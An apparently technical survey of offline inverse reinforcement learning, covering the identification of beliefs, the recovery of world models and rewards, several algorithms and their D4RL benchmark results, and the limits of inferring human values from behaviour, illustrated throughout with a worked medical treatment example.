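Economists have looked for restrictions that let them infer beliefs without assuming rational expectations. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a result by An, Hu and Xiao for decisions with a fixed final date. They assume that rewards and believed transition probabilities do not change over time. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices reflect only immediate rewards. Because those rewards are the same in earlier periods, differences in behaviour reflect what people expect to happen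 next. For decisions with no final date, they must assume that people's beliefs about at least one part of the state are correct.

The same survey reports evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs about its competitors. Assuming its beliefs were unbiased made the estimated effect of competition much too small, much as the doctor's mistaken belief makes harm seem less important.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who choose how much costly information to acquire before deciding. In the simplest version of the model, their choices can reveal the cost of information and some of their preferences, even if their initial beliefs are wrong and unknown to the analyst. The remaining preferences are harder to recover without knowing those beliefs. Once the analyst has identified all the preferences, the analyst can infer the beliefs.

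It may be enough to find predictions that hold under every plausible belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to study which actions an agent might take given uncertainty about its world model. If the doctor's believed risk is between 0.05 and 0.2, the cost of harm is between 5 and 20. The analyst can then predict that the doctor will choose the safe treatment at least 78% of the time after learning that the risk has risen to 0.5.

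### Recovering an agent's model from its Q-values

An artificial agent may provide much more information than its choices. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how to recover an agent's implicit model of the environment from its Q-values for several goals with known rewards. For each goal g, the Q-values satisfy

Q_g(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) ( r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′) )

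Everything except the probabilities P̂ is known, so each goal adds one linear equation. In a finite environment with as many goals as states, the equations have a unique solution for almost all reward functions. If each action has only one possible result, a single goal is usually enough. If an action has at most N possible results and the analyst knows which they are, N − 1 goals suffice.

The risky treatment has two possible results, so one goal is enough to infer the risk the doctor believes it carries. If harm is worth −10 and the doctor's Q-value for the risky treatment is −0.9, the believed risk must be 0.1. Changing only the policy or the discount factor cannot always replace adding more goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which Q-values for a single reward leave the dynamics ambiguous under every policy and discount factor.

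The P-learning algorithm adjusts a candidate model until it is consistent with the agent's Q-values. The test used an agent trained to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was 0.00012. Policies trained inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, although the agent had trained only on positions.

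In another test, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a car to particular positions and another to reach particular velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents may have learned similar models, as Letcher and colleagues suggest, but the extraction method could also have introduced the same errors into both extracted models.

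P-learning requires the agent's Q-values and the rewards it trained on. A developer may have these, but an analyst who has only a record of a doctor's decisions does not.

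## Recovering rewards without a world model

Errors in a world model can distort the inferred reward, so some researchers recover rewards without building one. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the data needed to estimate the dynamics grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In one version of Rust's bus problem, they add variables unrelated to the engine to each bus's record. Ten such variables with 20 possible values each give about 10^13 combinations. A model of the complete state would have to predict these variables too, although the manager's decisions depend only on mileage.

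The reward calculation needs much less than a complete prediction. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

so the dynamics matter only through one number for each state and action, the average value of the next state. For the risky treatment in the treatment example, this average is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. An analyst who knew it, and knew that the treatment's Q-value is −1.8, could work out that its immediate reward is −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0 without knowing the risk or the cost of harm separately.

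### IQ-Learn

Most IRL methods search for a reward and compute the best policy for each candidate. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, search for Q instead. Any Q determines a policy, with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a), and the formula above gives the one reward for which that Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The objective then depends on Q alone:

J(Q) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t ( Q(s_t,a_t) − γE[V(s_{t+1})] ) ] − E[V(s_0)] − penalty

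The first two terms are the same as in maximum-likelihood IRL, with the reward written in terms of Q. The penalty discourages extreme rewards. Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q, so the method doesn't need to train a reward and a policy against each other.

Without the penalty, the values of later states cancel as they did in the likelihood derivation, which leaves

E_expert[ Σ γ^t ( Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t) ) ] = E_expert[ Σ γ^t log π_Q(a_t|s_t) ]

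This is the objective of behaviour cloning, and it no longer contains the dynamics. Kang points out that adding any function of the state to Q leaves the objective unchanged. This is exactly equivalent to potential shaping of the reward, so only the penalty distinguishes between the shaped rewards.

A common penalty is the average squared reward over the expert's visits. If its weight is very small, IQ-Learn returns the reward with the smallest such average among those that fit the doctor's choices. In the treatment example, that reward is 0.11 for the safe treatment, −0.24 for the risky one, 0.02 for recovery and −0.24 for harm. The gap between recovery and harm is a quarter of its true size, and at a risk of 0.5 this reward predicts that the doctor will choose the safe treatment 82% of the time instead of 97%.

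The penalty produces these numbers because it weights each squared reward by how often the expert visits that state and action. Recovery accounts for 84% of the doctor's discounted time, so its reward is close to zero. A penalty that weighted all four rewards equally would choose the same rewards as gradient ascent starting from zero, and those rewards fit the doctor's choices just as well. Garg and colleagues also consider limits on the range or smoothness of the reward. Each option corresponds to a different measure of the distance between the policy's visitation frequencies and the expert's, but none is based on evidence about what the expert values.

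Kang and colleagues object that the Q-function from these methods may not satisfy the Bellman equation. In the lecture notes, Kang says more precisely that IQ-Learn's Q-function always satisfies the equation for the reward calculated from it, but that this reward may not be the expert's.

### The double-sampling problem

The analyst can tie Q to the true reward by using actions whose rewards are known. For such an action, Q(s,a) should equal r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], and the difference between the two sides is called the Bellman error. The data contain only one next state for each decision, so the obvious approach is to replace the average E[V(s′)] with V(s′) at the observed next state and minimise the average squared difference.

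This gives the wrong answer when outcomes are random. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so

E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q)² ] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s′))

The variance depends on Q through V, so minimising the left-hand side favours values that vary little between next states, even if they are wrong. Data from more patients would make the estimate of the left-hand side more accurate but would not remove this bias. This is called the double-sampling problem, because two independent next states sampled from the same state and action would solve it. Multiplying the errors computed from the two samples, instead of squaring one error, gives the squared Bellman error on average.

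Suppose the analyst knows every reward except that of harm, and the doctor's choices have already shown that Q(risky) is −1.8. With unlimited data, the loss for different total costs of harm is:

| Total cost of harm | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Loss minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 4.05 |
| 10 (true) | 0 | 12.96 | 12.96 |

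The loss is lowest at a cost of 2, a fifth of the true cost. The squared penalty in IQ-Learn has a similar bias if the algorithm calculates rewards from single next states.

### The correction

Kang and colleagues remove the variance without modelling the dynamics. The average squared distance between V(s′) and a number ζ is smallest when ζ is the mean of V(s′), and that smallest distance is the variance. Therefore

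(r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q)² ] − γ² min_ζ E[ (V(s′) − ζ)² ]

Both averages on the right can be estimated from single next states. In the last row of the table, the best ζ is −2, the average squared distance is 16, and subtracting 0.81 × 16 = 12.96 brings the loss to zero.

For a large problem, ζ becomes a function ζ(s,a), such as a neural network that predicts the value of the next state. Subtracting the smallest regression error is the same as maximising the negative of the error, so the complete problem is to minimise over Q and maximise over ζ.

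### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues call their algorithm GLADIUS (Gradient-based Learning with Ascent-Descent for Inverse Utility learning from Samples). It requires an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows, in every state. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw batches of recorded transitions.
2. With Q fixed, adjust ζ to reduce the average of (V(s′) − ζ(s,a))².
3. With ζ fixed, adjust Q to reduce the average of −log π_Q(a|s) plus, for anchor actions only, (r + γV(s′) − Q)² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ)².

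After the last round, the reward estimate is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

The choice likelihood determines the differences between the Q-values of actions in a state, and the anchor term determines their overall level. The anchor term uses only anchor actions because the rewards of other actions are still unknown. Step 2 uses all the recorded actions, since the final calculation needs ζ for each of them. If every action has only one possible result, the variance is zero and the algorithm can skip ζ.

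GLADIUS could not recover the reward of harm in the treatment example, because the analyst would have to supply it as the anchor in that state.

### What the convergence proof assumes

The loss in step 3 is generally not convex in the parameters of a neural network. Kang and colleagues instead prove that it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition: for some c > 0,

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ c( f(θ) − f* )

where f* is the lowest possible value of f. The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum. A sum of two functions with this property doesn't always have it, but here the choice likelihood controls the differences between actions and the anchor term controls the levels, so between them they cover every direction in which Q can change.

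The proof assumes that:

- the expert is soft-optimal and the anchor rewards are correct;
- some setting of the parameters represents the true Q exactly;
- small changes in the parameters can move the outputs of the Q and ζ networks independently at all the distinct points where the loss evaluates them.

The third condition holds for linear models with enough independent features and, with high probability, for very wide neural networks under standard conditions. With suitable step sizes and a further condition linking the loss to the error in Q, the root-mean-square error in Q after T rounds on N transitions is, in the best case the theorem covers, of order

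1/√N + 1/T^(1/4)

Halving the first part takes four times as much data, and halving the second takes 16 times as many rounds. By comparison, Zeng and colleagues guarantee a global maximum only for linear rewards. But the error in Q is averaged over the expert's visits, so it can be small even if the estimates for actions the expert rarely chose are poor.

The third assumption also creates a problem for the correction, because a network that meets it can fit any set of values at the recorded state-action pairs. If no pair occurs twice, ζ can match every observed V(s′) exactly. The regression error is then zero, so nothing is subtracted and the loss is the biased one again. In the treatment example, this could happen if each patient had a unique combination of age and blood pressure and the network memorised each outcome. The inferred cost of harm would again be 2. The correction works only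 if the network averages over similar patients, and minimising the loss on the recorded data does not ensure this.

### BiCQL-ML

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between two regressions and needs neither a world model nor a separately trained policy. The first holds the reward fixed and fits Q(s,a) to r(s,a) + γV(s′), where V comes from an older copy of the Q network. It also adds the penalty

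α( log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) )

where the sum runs over all actions b, and a is the recorded action. This penalty comes from conservative Q-learning and lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. The second regression holds Q fixed and fits r(s,a) to Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Park uses a regression here because, once Q is fixed, the likelihood of the expert's actions no longer depends on the reward and its gradient is zero.

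Each regression holds the next state's value fixed, so that value's variance does not affect which fit is best and the double-sampling bias does not arise. However, repeating such regressions may not converge, as Kang explains for similar methods in economics.

The penalty, −α log π_Q(a|s), is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choice, scaled by α. Only this term uses the expert's choices as evidence of preference. If α were zero, the first regression would find the Q for the current reward and the second would recover the same reward. The penalty is averaged over the whole dataset, so if the data include less skilled decision-makers, Q has to fit their choices too.

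Park proves that the algorithm converges to a single reward by assuming that each full round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. This assumption fails if the reward can take any form. If a round leaves one reward unchanged, it also leaves every shaped version of that reward unchanged, because shaping affects neither the fit of the regressions nor the penalty. Park's proof that the expert is optimal also gives the expert's action a probability of 1, which contradicts the assumption that the expert takes every action with positive probability.

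### AVRIL

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) estimates a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Its method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), trains one network to give a mean and variance for the reward of each state and action, and another to estimate Q. The objective favours Q-values that make the expert's actions likely, a reward distribution close to a prior, and agreement between that distribution and the rewards implied by Q, which are Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) for consecutive recorded decisions.

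The analyst gets a measure of uncertainty without repeatedly solving the decision problem. However, each implied reward is computed from a single next state. With the correct Q-values, the risky treatment's implied reward is −1.8 + 9 = 7.2 when the patient is harmed and −1.8 when the patient recovers. These average to the true reward of 0, but their standard deviation is 3.6, and adding more patients does not reduce it. Some of the reported uncertainty about the reward may be randomness in patients' outcomes.

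### Comparing the two routes

The main advantage of model-free methods is that they do not simulate trajectories, so prediction errors cannot build up over many steps and a policy cannot exploit a world model's errors. They also do not have to predict details of the next state that have no effect on its value.

These methods still have to learn from the same outcomes. If the doctor's record contains 31 patients on the risky treatment, and the values of harm and recovery are known to be −10 and 0, the estimated average value of the next state has a standard error of 0.72. The estimate of the treatment's immediate reward then has a standard error of 0.65, the same as if the analyst had used those 31 patients to estimate the risk. Kang and colleagues show in an appendix that this holds more generally. When states recur in the data, GLADIUS's corrected loss is the squared Bellman error calculated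 with the observed transition frequencies. In a small problem, then, GLADIUS implicitly uses the same table of frequencies that a simple world model contains.

The model-free approach therefore helps most when the state has many variables but few of them affect its value. A world model works better when there are plenty of transition data from other people. Kang and colleagues assume that all the data come from the expert, although the regression for ζ could in principle use anyone's transitions. Neither approach can recover the outcomes of actions that nobody took. If a doctor always chooses the safe treatment, both ζ for the risky one and a world model's prediction of its outcome would be guesses.

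Whether the analyst needs to estimate the dynamics also depends on how the reward will be used. If a hospital introduces a bonus for choosing the safe treatment, the analyst can add the bonus to the recovered reward, relabel the recorded transitions with the new rewards and run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on them. Kang and colleagues note that this requires no estimate of the dynamics, but that analyzing a change in the dynamics does.

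If a new version of the drug raises the risk of harm to 0.5, the average value of the next state after the risky treatment falls from −2 to −5. An analyst cannot calculate the new average from the old one alone, because the old one combines the risk with the values of harm and recovery. An analyst with a world model can update the risk and solve the decision problem again, but one who used GLADIUS must first build a model.

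## What the experiments measured and found

Most of the evidence about how well offline IRL works comes from simulated robots, usually the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D and HalfCheetah. They move in a vertical plane in the MuJoCo simulator, where the true reward is mainly for forward speed. Researchers run the algorithm on recorded data without giving it this reward, then let the learned policy control the robot. The score is the policy's return, its total true reward over an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

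The transition data usually come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues used three kinds of dataset for each robot. "Medium" contains a million transitions from a moderately good policy. "Medium-replay" contains every transition recorded while a policy trained up to a set level. "Medium-expert" combines medium data with a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The demonstrations are separate and consist of one, five or ten expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each.

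The expert is a program trained on the true reward with soft actor-critic. That algorithm maximises reward plus entropy, so the benchmark's expert is almost exactly the kind that the methods assume.

### Results for Offline ML-IRL

Zeng and colleagues compared Offline ML-IRL with CLARE, behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, which imitates the expert by matching visitation frequencies. The table leaves out CLARE, whose scores need separate discussion. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE have one score per row because they did not use the transition data. Each score is the average of six runs.

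| Robot | Expert trajectories | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1,751 | 2,395 | 3,366 | 844 | 2,418 | 3,534 |
| Hopper | 5 | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,461 | 2,890 | 3,351 | 3,237 | 3,443 | 3,513 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 7,690 | 9,313 | 10,812 | 2,799 | −176 | 12,108 |
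| HalfCheetah | 5 | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 7,706 | 9,383 | 11,276 | 4,936 | 3,249 | 12,156 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 4,122 | 4,101 | 4,049 | 1,248 | 1,795 | 5,284 |
| Walker2D | 5 | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |
| Walker2D | 10 | 4,195 | 4,093 | 4,364 | 2,823 | 3,047 | 5,366 |

With five trajectories and medium-expert data, Offline ML-IRL reached 92% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and scored two and a half times as high as behaviour cloning. On Hopper with medium data, it scored lower than all three alternatives, including CLARE, which scored 3,015.

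Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the six runs, Offline ML-IRL's lead over ValueDICE on Walker2D with medium data and five trajectories is 798, with a standard error of about 800. With a single trajectory, the lead is 2,327, with a standard error of about 580. On HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, its lead over behaviour cloning is 6,759, with a standard error of about 1,200. The method's advantage is therefore clearest on HalfCheetah, and on Walker2D when demonstrations are scarce.

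The number of demonstrations made little difference to Offline ML-IRL's score on HalfCheetah. Increasing it from one to ten raised the score by 4% with medium-expert data and by almost nothing with medium data. With five demonstrations, replacing medium data with medium-expert data raised the score by 47%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this gain to better coverage of the states and actions that the expert visits, as their theory predicts.

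This dependence on transition data also makes the comparison with behaviour cloning and ValueDICE hard to interpret. With five trajectories, those two methods learned from 5,000 transitions, while Offline ML-IRL also had a much larger dataset for its world model. Zeng and colleagues withheld that dataset from the other two because they perform better without it, which is reasonable, since they would otherwise learn to imitate a mediocre policy. But the results can't separate the benefit of inferring a reward from the benefit of knowing more about the dynamics. An imitation method that also learns from the transition data would be a better comparison. Zeng and colleagues cite such a method, published by Chang and colleagues in 2021, but did not test it.

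### Results for other offline methods

Yue and colleagues also tested CLARE with much less data. They gave each algorithm 10,000 state-action pairs, all from an expert or half from an expert and half from a medium or random policy. They also added Ant, a four-legged robot. CLARE scored highest in 11 of the 12 settings, and IQ-Learn beat it on Hopper with expert data. But CLARE's HalfCheetah score with 10,000 expert pairs was 4,975, less than half the expert's 10,749. In a separate test with 50,000 medium pairs, it needed 50,000 expert pairs to reach 10,930.

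*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two algorithms that infer the expert's beliefs along with the reward. Wei and colleagues report that, with ten expert trajectories, their algorithms beat the others in six of nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, perhaps because planning for worst-case dynamics was too cautious there. The more complete of the two algorithms usually scored higher, but its performance sometimes alternated between near-optimal and mediocre during training. Without a simulator, an analyst would struggle to tell which kind of policy they had when they stopped training.

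Park tested BiCQL-ML, which has no world model, on the same four robots as CLARE. With one expert trajectory, it did best on three, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. Park did not compare it with Offline ML-IRL or CLARE. To score BiCQL-ML, Park trained a policy on the finished reward with soft actor-critic and counted the environment steps needed. The policy therefore seems to have learned by acting in the simulator, an advantage that behaviour cloning did not have.

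Ahn, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *OffSim*, report the highest returns among these methods on small D4RL datasets. They gave each algorithm 20,000 transitions, from one policy or from two in equal parts. OffSim scored highest in 13 of 15 settings. The other two went to a method labelled ML-IRL, presumably Offline ML-IRL:

| Robot | Data | OffSim | ML-IRL | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
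|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert and medium | 3,823 | 3,224 | 2,558 | 3,632 | 3,066 |
| Walker2D | Expert and medium | 5,236 | 4,244 | 3,426 | 4,495 | 2,869 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert and medium | 11,620 | 9,468 | 4,770 | 4,892 | 2,426 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium and random | 5,437 | 7,677 | 3,919 | 2 | −9 |

OffSim trains a reward function and a transition model against each other. The reward function learns to score recorded transitions above the model's predictions, while the model learns to predict varied next states that score highly. When there are two datasets, the reward function must also score the expert's transitions higher on average than those in the other dataset, by a set margin.

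In the single-dataset version, both sides of this comparison use the expert's states and actions and differ only in the next state. If the transition model were exact, the two sides would cancel for every reward, and the penalty on large rewards would set the reward to zero. The reward in this version therefore depends on the model's errors rather than on which actions the expert preferred. Ahn and colleagues also train the policy with a term that pulls it towards the recorded expert actions, as CLARE does. OffSim's high returns are good evidence that it produces capable policies, but much weaker evidence that it recovers what the expert wanted.

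### CLARE's conflicting scores

CLARE's results on HalfCheetah depend heavily on who ran the test:

| Tested by | Expert data | Other data | CLARE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 | 5,000 medium | 4,889 |
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 | 50,000 medium | 4,978 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 10,000 | 10,000 medium | 4,770 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 million medium | 841 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | Medium-expert | 623 |

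CLARE's imitation of the mixed data, which Zeng and colleagues blame for its low scores, can't fully explain them. A policy that imitated only the medium data should score about as well as the medium policy, whose return Yue and colleagues reported as 4,668. CLARE also did well when Yue and colleagues tested it with ten times as much medium data as expert data.

The demonstrations may matter more. Yue and colleagues drew expert pairs at random from a large dataset, so their 5,000 pairs could come from many episodes. Zeng and colleagues used five complete trajectories, which probably cover fewer situations. The settings may also have suited one test better than the other.

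There may also be a reporting error. For CLARE on HalfCheetah with medium data, Zeng and colleagues report a score of 841.46 with a spread of 344.06 for both five and ten trajectories. The two medium-replay scores are also identical. Separate runs would almost never match so exactly, so some of these numbers are probably copies. Wei and colleagues took their scores for competing methods from Zeng and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods, so any error carries over to their comparison.

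### Choosing settings with the hidden reward

In these experiments, the algorithm runs without access to the true reward, but researchers often use that reward to choose the algorithm's settings. Yue and colleagues tried three levels of conservatism for CLARE on each task and kept the one with the highest score. On HalfCheetah with expert and random data, CLARE scored 453, 1,119 and 849 at the three levels. Offline ML-IRL's penalty settings came from earlier work that had tuned them on tasks with known rewards.

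A hospital with a record of one doctor's decisions has no such score. It could compare settings by how well they predict decisions left out of the training data, but very different rewards can predict those decisions equally well. In the treatment example, changing the uncertainty penalty changed how much weight the inferred reward gave to harm, but not the fit. The published scores therefore reflect well-chosen settings, and an analyst may do worse in practice.

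### Why a high return says little about the reward

A wrong reward can produce a higher return than the right one. The doctor in the treatment example chooses the safe treatment 69% of the time, for an average reward of −1.25. If an analyst inferred a penalty for harm of 20 instead of the true 10, the resulting policy would choose the safe treatment 93% of the time and average −1.06. The standard test would count this as an improvement on the doctor.

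Something similar may have happened in Ahn and colleagues' tests. On Hopper with only medium data, the demonstrator's return was 1,789, but OffSim scored 3,089 and ML-IRL scored 2,866. A policy that reproduced the demonstrator's visitation frequencies would have had the same return, so the learned policies must have behaved quite differently. Yet the comparison treats the higher score as better, which is sensible if the goal is a fast robot but less so if it is to learn what the demonstrator was trying to do.

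The robots' task is simple enough that an incomplete learned reward can still lead to a high return. When most of the true reward is for moving forward, for example, a learned reward can capture only speed and miss the cost of using the motors. Hopper and Walker2D episodes also end when the robot falls, so even a constant positive reward encourages it to stay upright. A medical reward, by contrast, may depend on several outcomes that trade off against each other, and getting one trade-off wrong could change which treatment is best.

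Ahn and colleagues examined OffSim's learned reward on HalfCheetah transitions held out from training. The reward averaged 1.00 for expert data, 0.18 for medium data and −0.28 for random data. This shows that the reward can distinguish expert behaviour in new data, but a classifier trained to tell the datasets apart could do the same without representing anyone's preferences.

### Comparing the inferred reward with the true one

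Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, compare learned and true rewards directly. They introduce an offline method called LFIRL, which starts by training a diffusion policy on the demonstrations. This is a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise, and in doing so it learns how the log-probability of an action changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert with continuous actions,

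∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a)

because V(s) does not depend on the action. LFIRL fits a Q-function to these gradients, which determines Q except for an unknown function of the state. This is the same ambiguity as potential shaping. To choose that function, LFIRL keeps the implied rewards small and sets Q to zero in absorbing states, which an agent can never leave. It then calculates the reward from Q and the value of the next state, without repeatedly training a policy.

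The tests covered three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. Over these six tasks, LFIRL's reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward. Zeng and colleagues' online algorithm from 2022 came second with 0.69. CLARE scored 0.54 and IQ-Learn 0.53, while Offline ML-IRL came last of the nine methods with 0.47. LFIRL also had the highest rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards, at 0.85, and Offline ML-IRL had the lowest, at 0.54. LFIRL took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task, compared with 2.1 to 6.8 for Offline ML-IRL.

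The two maximum-likelihood algorithms got different results despite having nearly the same objective. The offline version's learned model and uncertainty penalty may both have distorted the reward, but the gap could also come from settings that Zeng and colleagues chose for the running robots.

Correlation has a serious weakness as a measure of reward recovery, because potential shaping changes it. The table compares three rewards for the treatment example with the true one, giving equal weight to the two treatments, recovery and harm:

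| Reward | Correlation with the true reward | Safe choices at risk 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 69% |
| Shaped, Φ = 10 | −0.26 | 69% |
| Shaped, Φ = 20 | −0.53 | 69% |
| Cost of harm halved | 0.90 | 47.5% |

The shaped rewards are equivalent to the true reward and predict the doctor's choices perfectly, but they correlate negatively with it. Halving the penalty for harm gives a reward that has a correlation of 0.90 with the true one but makes the wrong predictions. Correlation with the true reward can therefore be a misleading measure of whether a recovered reward leads to the right decisions.

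LFIRL assigns zero reward to absorbing states, which also gives it an advantage when their true reward is zero, as Chen and colleagues assume. In the treatment example, recovery and harm are both absorbing states, so LFIRL would give both zero reward, and the doctor's caution would look like a dislike of prescribing the risky drug.

No method performs best on every test. OffSim has the highest published returns on 20,000 transitions from the running robots, and LFIRL has the best reward correlations on mazes and manipulation tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test OffSim, and neither group tested the two algorithms from *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

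### Reusing a reward on other data

Zeng and colleagues tested reward transfer by inferring a reward with medium-expert data and using it to label the medium-replay transitions. This test is more informative about the reward than the usual score. It succeeded, which showed that the reward was useful for states and actions generated by a different policy.

However, both datasets came from the same robot with the same dynamics, so a badly shaped reward, such as the doctor's Φ = 10 reward, could pass this test.

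*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar test on a real robot arm. The researchers labelled the same 150 demonstrations with four learned rewards, then trained a policy on each version with the same offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy trained with the reward from their method, DiTaR, succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, while the next best policy succeeded in 13. Because only the reward differed, the gap is good evidence that DiTaR's reward was more useful for training.

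The comparison did not include behaviour cloning or a constant reward. Either would have shown how much a policy could learn from the demonstrations without an informative reward. These controls would also be useful in Zeng and colleagues' test, especially on Hopper and Walker2D.

### What a direct test would require

To test reward recovery directly, researchers need an expert whose true reward they know and a comparison that accounts for potential-based shaping. Comparing rewards up to shaping in the original environment is not enough, because it only compares policies. A behaviour-cloning model could pass that test by using log π(a|s) as its "reward", since the soft-optimal policy for that reward is the clone under any dynamics.

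One solution is to give every method the correct reward for an anchor action in each state, then compare the rewards it recovers for the other actions with their true values. This would suit GLADIUS, but many tasks have no natural anchor action.

Changing the dynamics would be a more widely applicable test. Researchers would infer the reward offline, fix it, and use it to train a policy in an accurate simulator of a changed environment, for example one where the robot has a heavier leg or the floor is slippery. They should run the test with and without the uncertainty penalty, because the inferred reward may depend on that penalty. They should compare the new policy's return with those of a policy trained on the true reward, a clone of the original expert, and a policy trained on a constant reward.

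Researchers could also repeat the inference with the true dynamics in place of the world model. If the reward then transferred much better, the world model would be the main source of error, but if it still transferred poorly, the problem would more likely be the demonstrations or potential shaping. Starting from several initial rewards would help reveal shaping, because the recovered rewards would fit the expert's demonstrations equally well but lead to different behavior in the new environment.

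Parts of this test have already been done. Zeng and colleagues' 2022 experiment with the disabled ant changed the dynamics, but the algorithm had learned its reward by acting in the simulator. None of the offline robot experiments described here changed the dynamics. Hao and colleagues' sepsis test did, and more accurate action values barely improved the treatment policy, which is a reason to measure decisions as well as numerical error.

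## Learning values from experts who err

In most of the experiments so far, the expert was a program trained on a known reward. People's values are not written down, and people make mistakes that no simple formula captures. Some researchers still hope to use human behaviour to teach AI systems what people value. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that machines should serve people's preferences instead of objectives written by a designer, that they should start out uncertain about those preferences, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also treats reward inference as central to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems' objectives match what people want.

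The argument for learning values from demonstrations has three premises:

1. What people do is evidence of what they want.
2. The analyst's assumption about how people turn wants into actions is accurate enough.
3. The inferred reward remains a good guide when a system optimises it in new situations.

If all three hold, a system that optimises the inferred reward will do roughly what people want.

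### Behaviour as evidence of preferences

An expert's actions depend on the available options as well as the expert's preferences. Suppose the hospital in the treatment example runs out of the risky drug on a fifth of days, and the record does not show this. The doctor then gives the safe treatment to 75% of patients instead of 69%. An analyst who assumes both treatments were always available will infer a total penalty for harm of 11.7 instead of 10. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that mistakes about a person's options can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

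Someone else may also have influenced the experts' behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An offline learner cannot manipulate the people in its dataset, because their behaviour has already been recorded, but earlier advertising may have affected that behaviour.

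People also change how they act as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several methods for handling human error assume that a person's policy stays fixed. A doctor's first hundred prescriptions of a new drug may show more about how the doctor was learning to use it than about how much weight the doctor gives to avoiding harm.

### Separating what people want from how they pursue it

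Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They do this by choosing the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless the analyst assumes something about the planner.

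Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how far a policy can fall short of the best one, a gap called regret. For any policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. The table shows five explanations for why a doctor always chooses the safe treatment. The middle three are Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" explanations, and the last reverses both the reward and the planner of the first.

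| Explanation | What the doctor wants | How the doctor chooses | What a competent agent with this reward would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Healthy patients and pleasant treatments | The best action | Safe treatment |
| Indifferent | Nothing | The same action whatever the reward | Either |
| Greedy | To do exactly what the record shows | The highest immediate reward | Safe treatment |
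| Anti-greedy | To avoid doing what the record shows | The lowest immediate reward | Risky treatment |
| Anti-rational | Harmed patients and unpleasant treatments | The worst action | Risky treatment |

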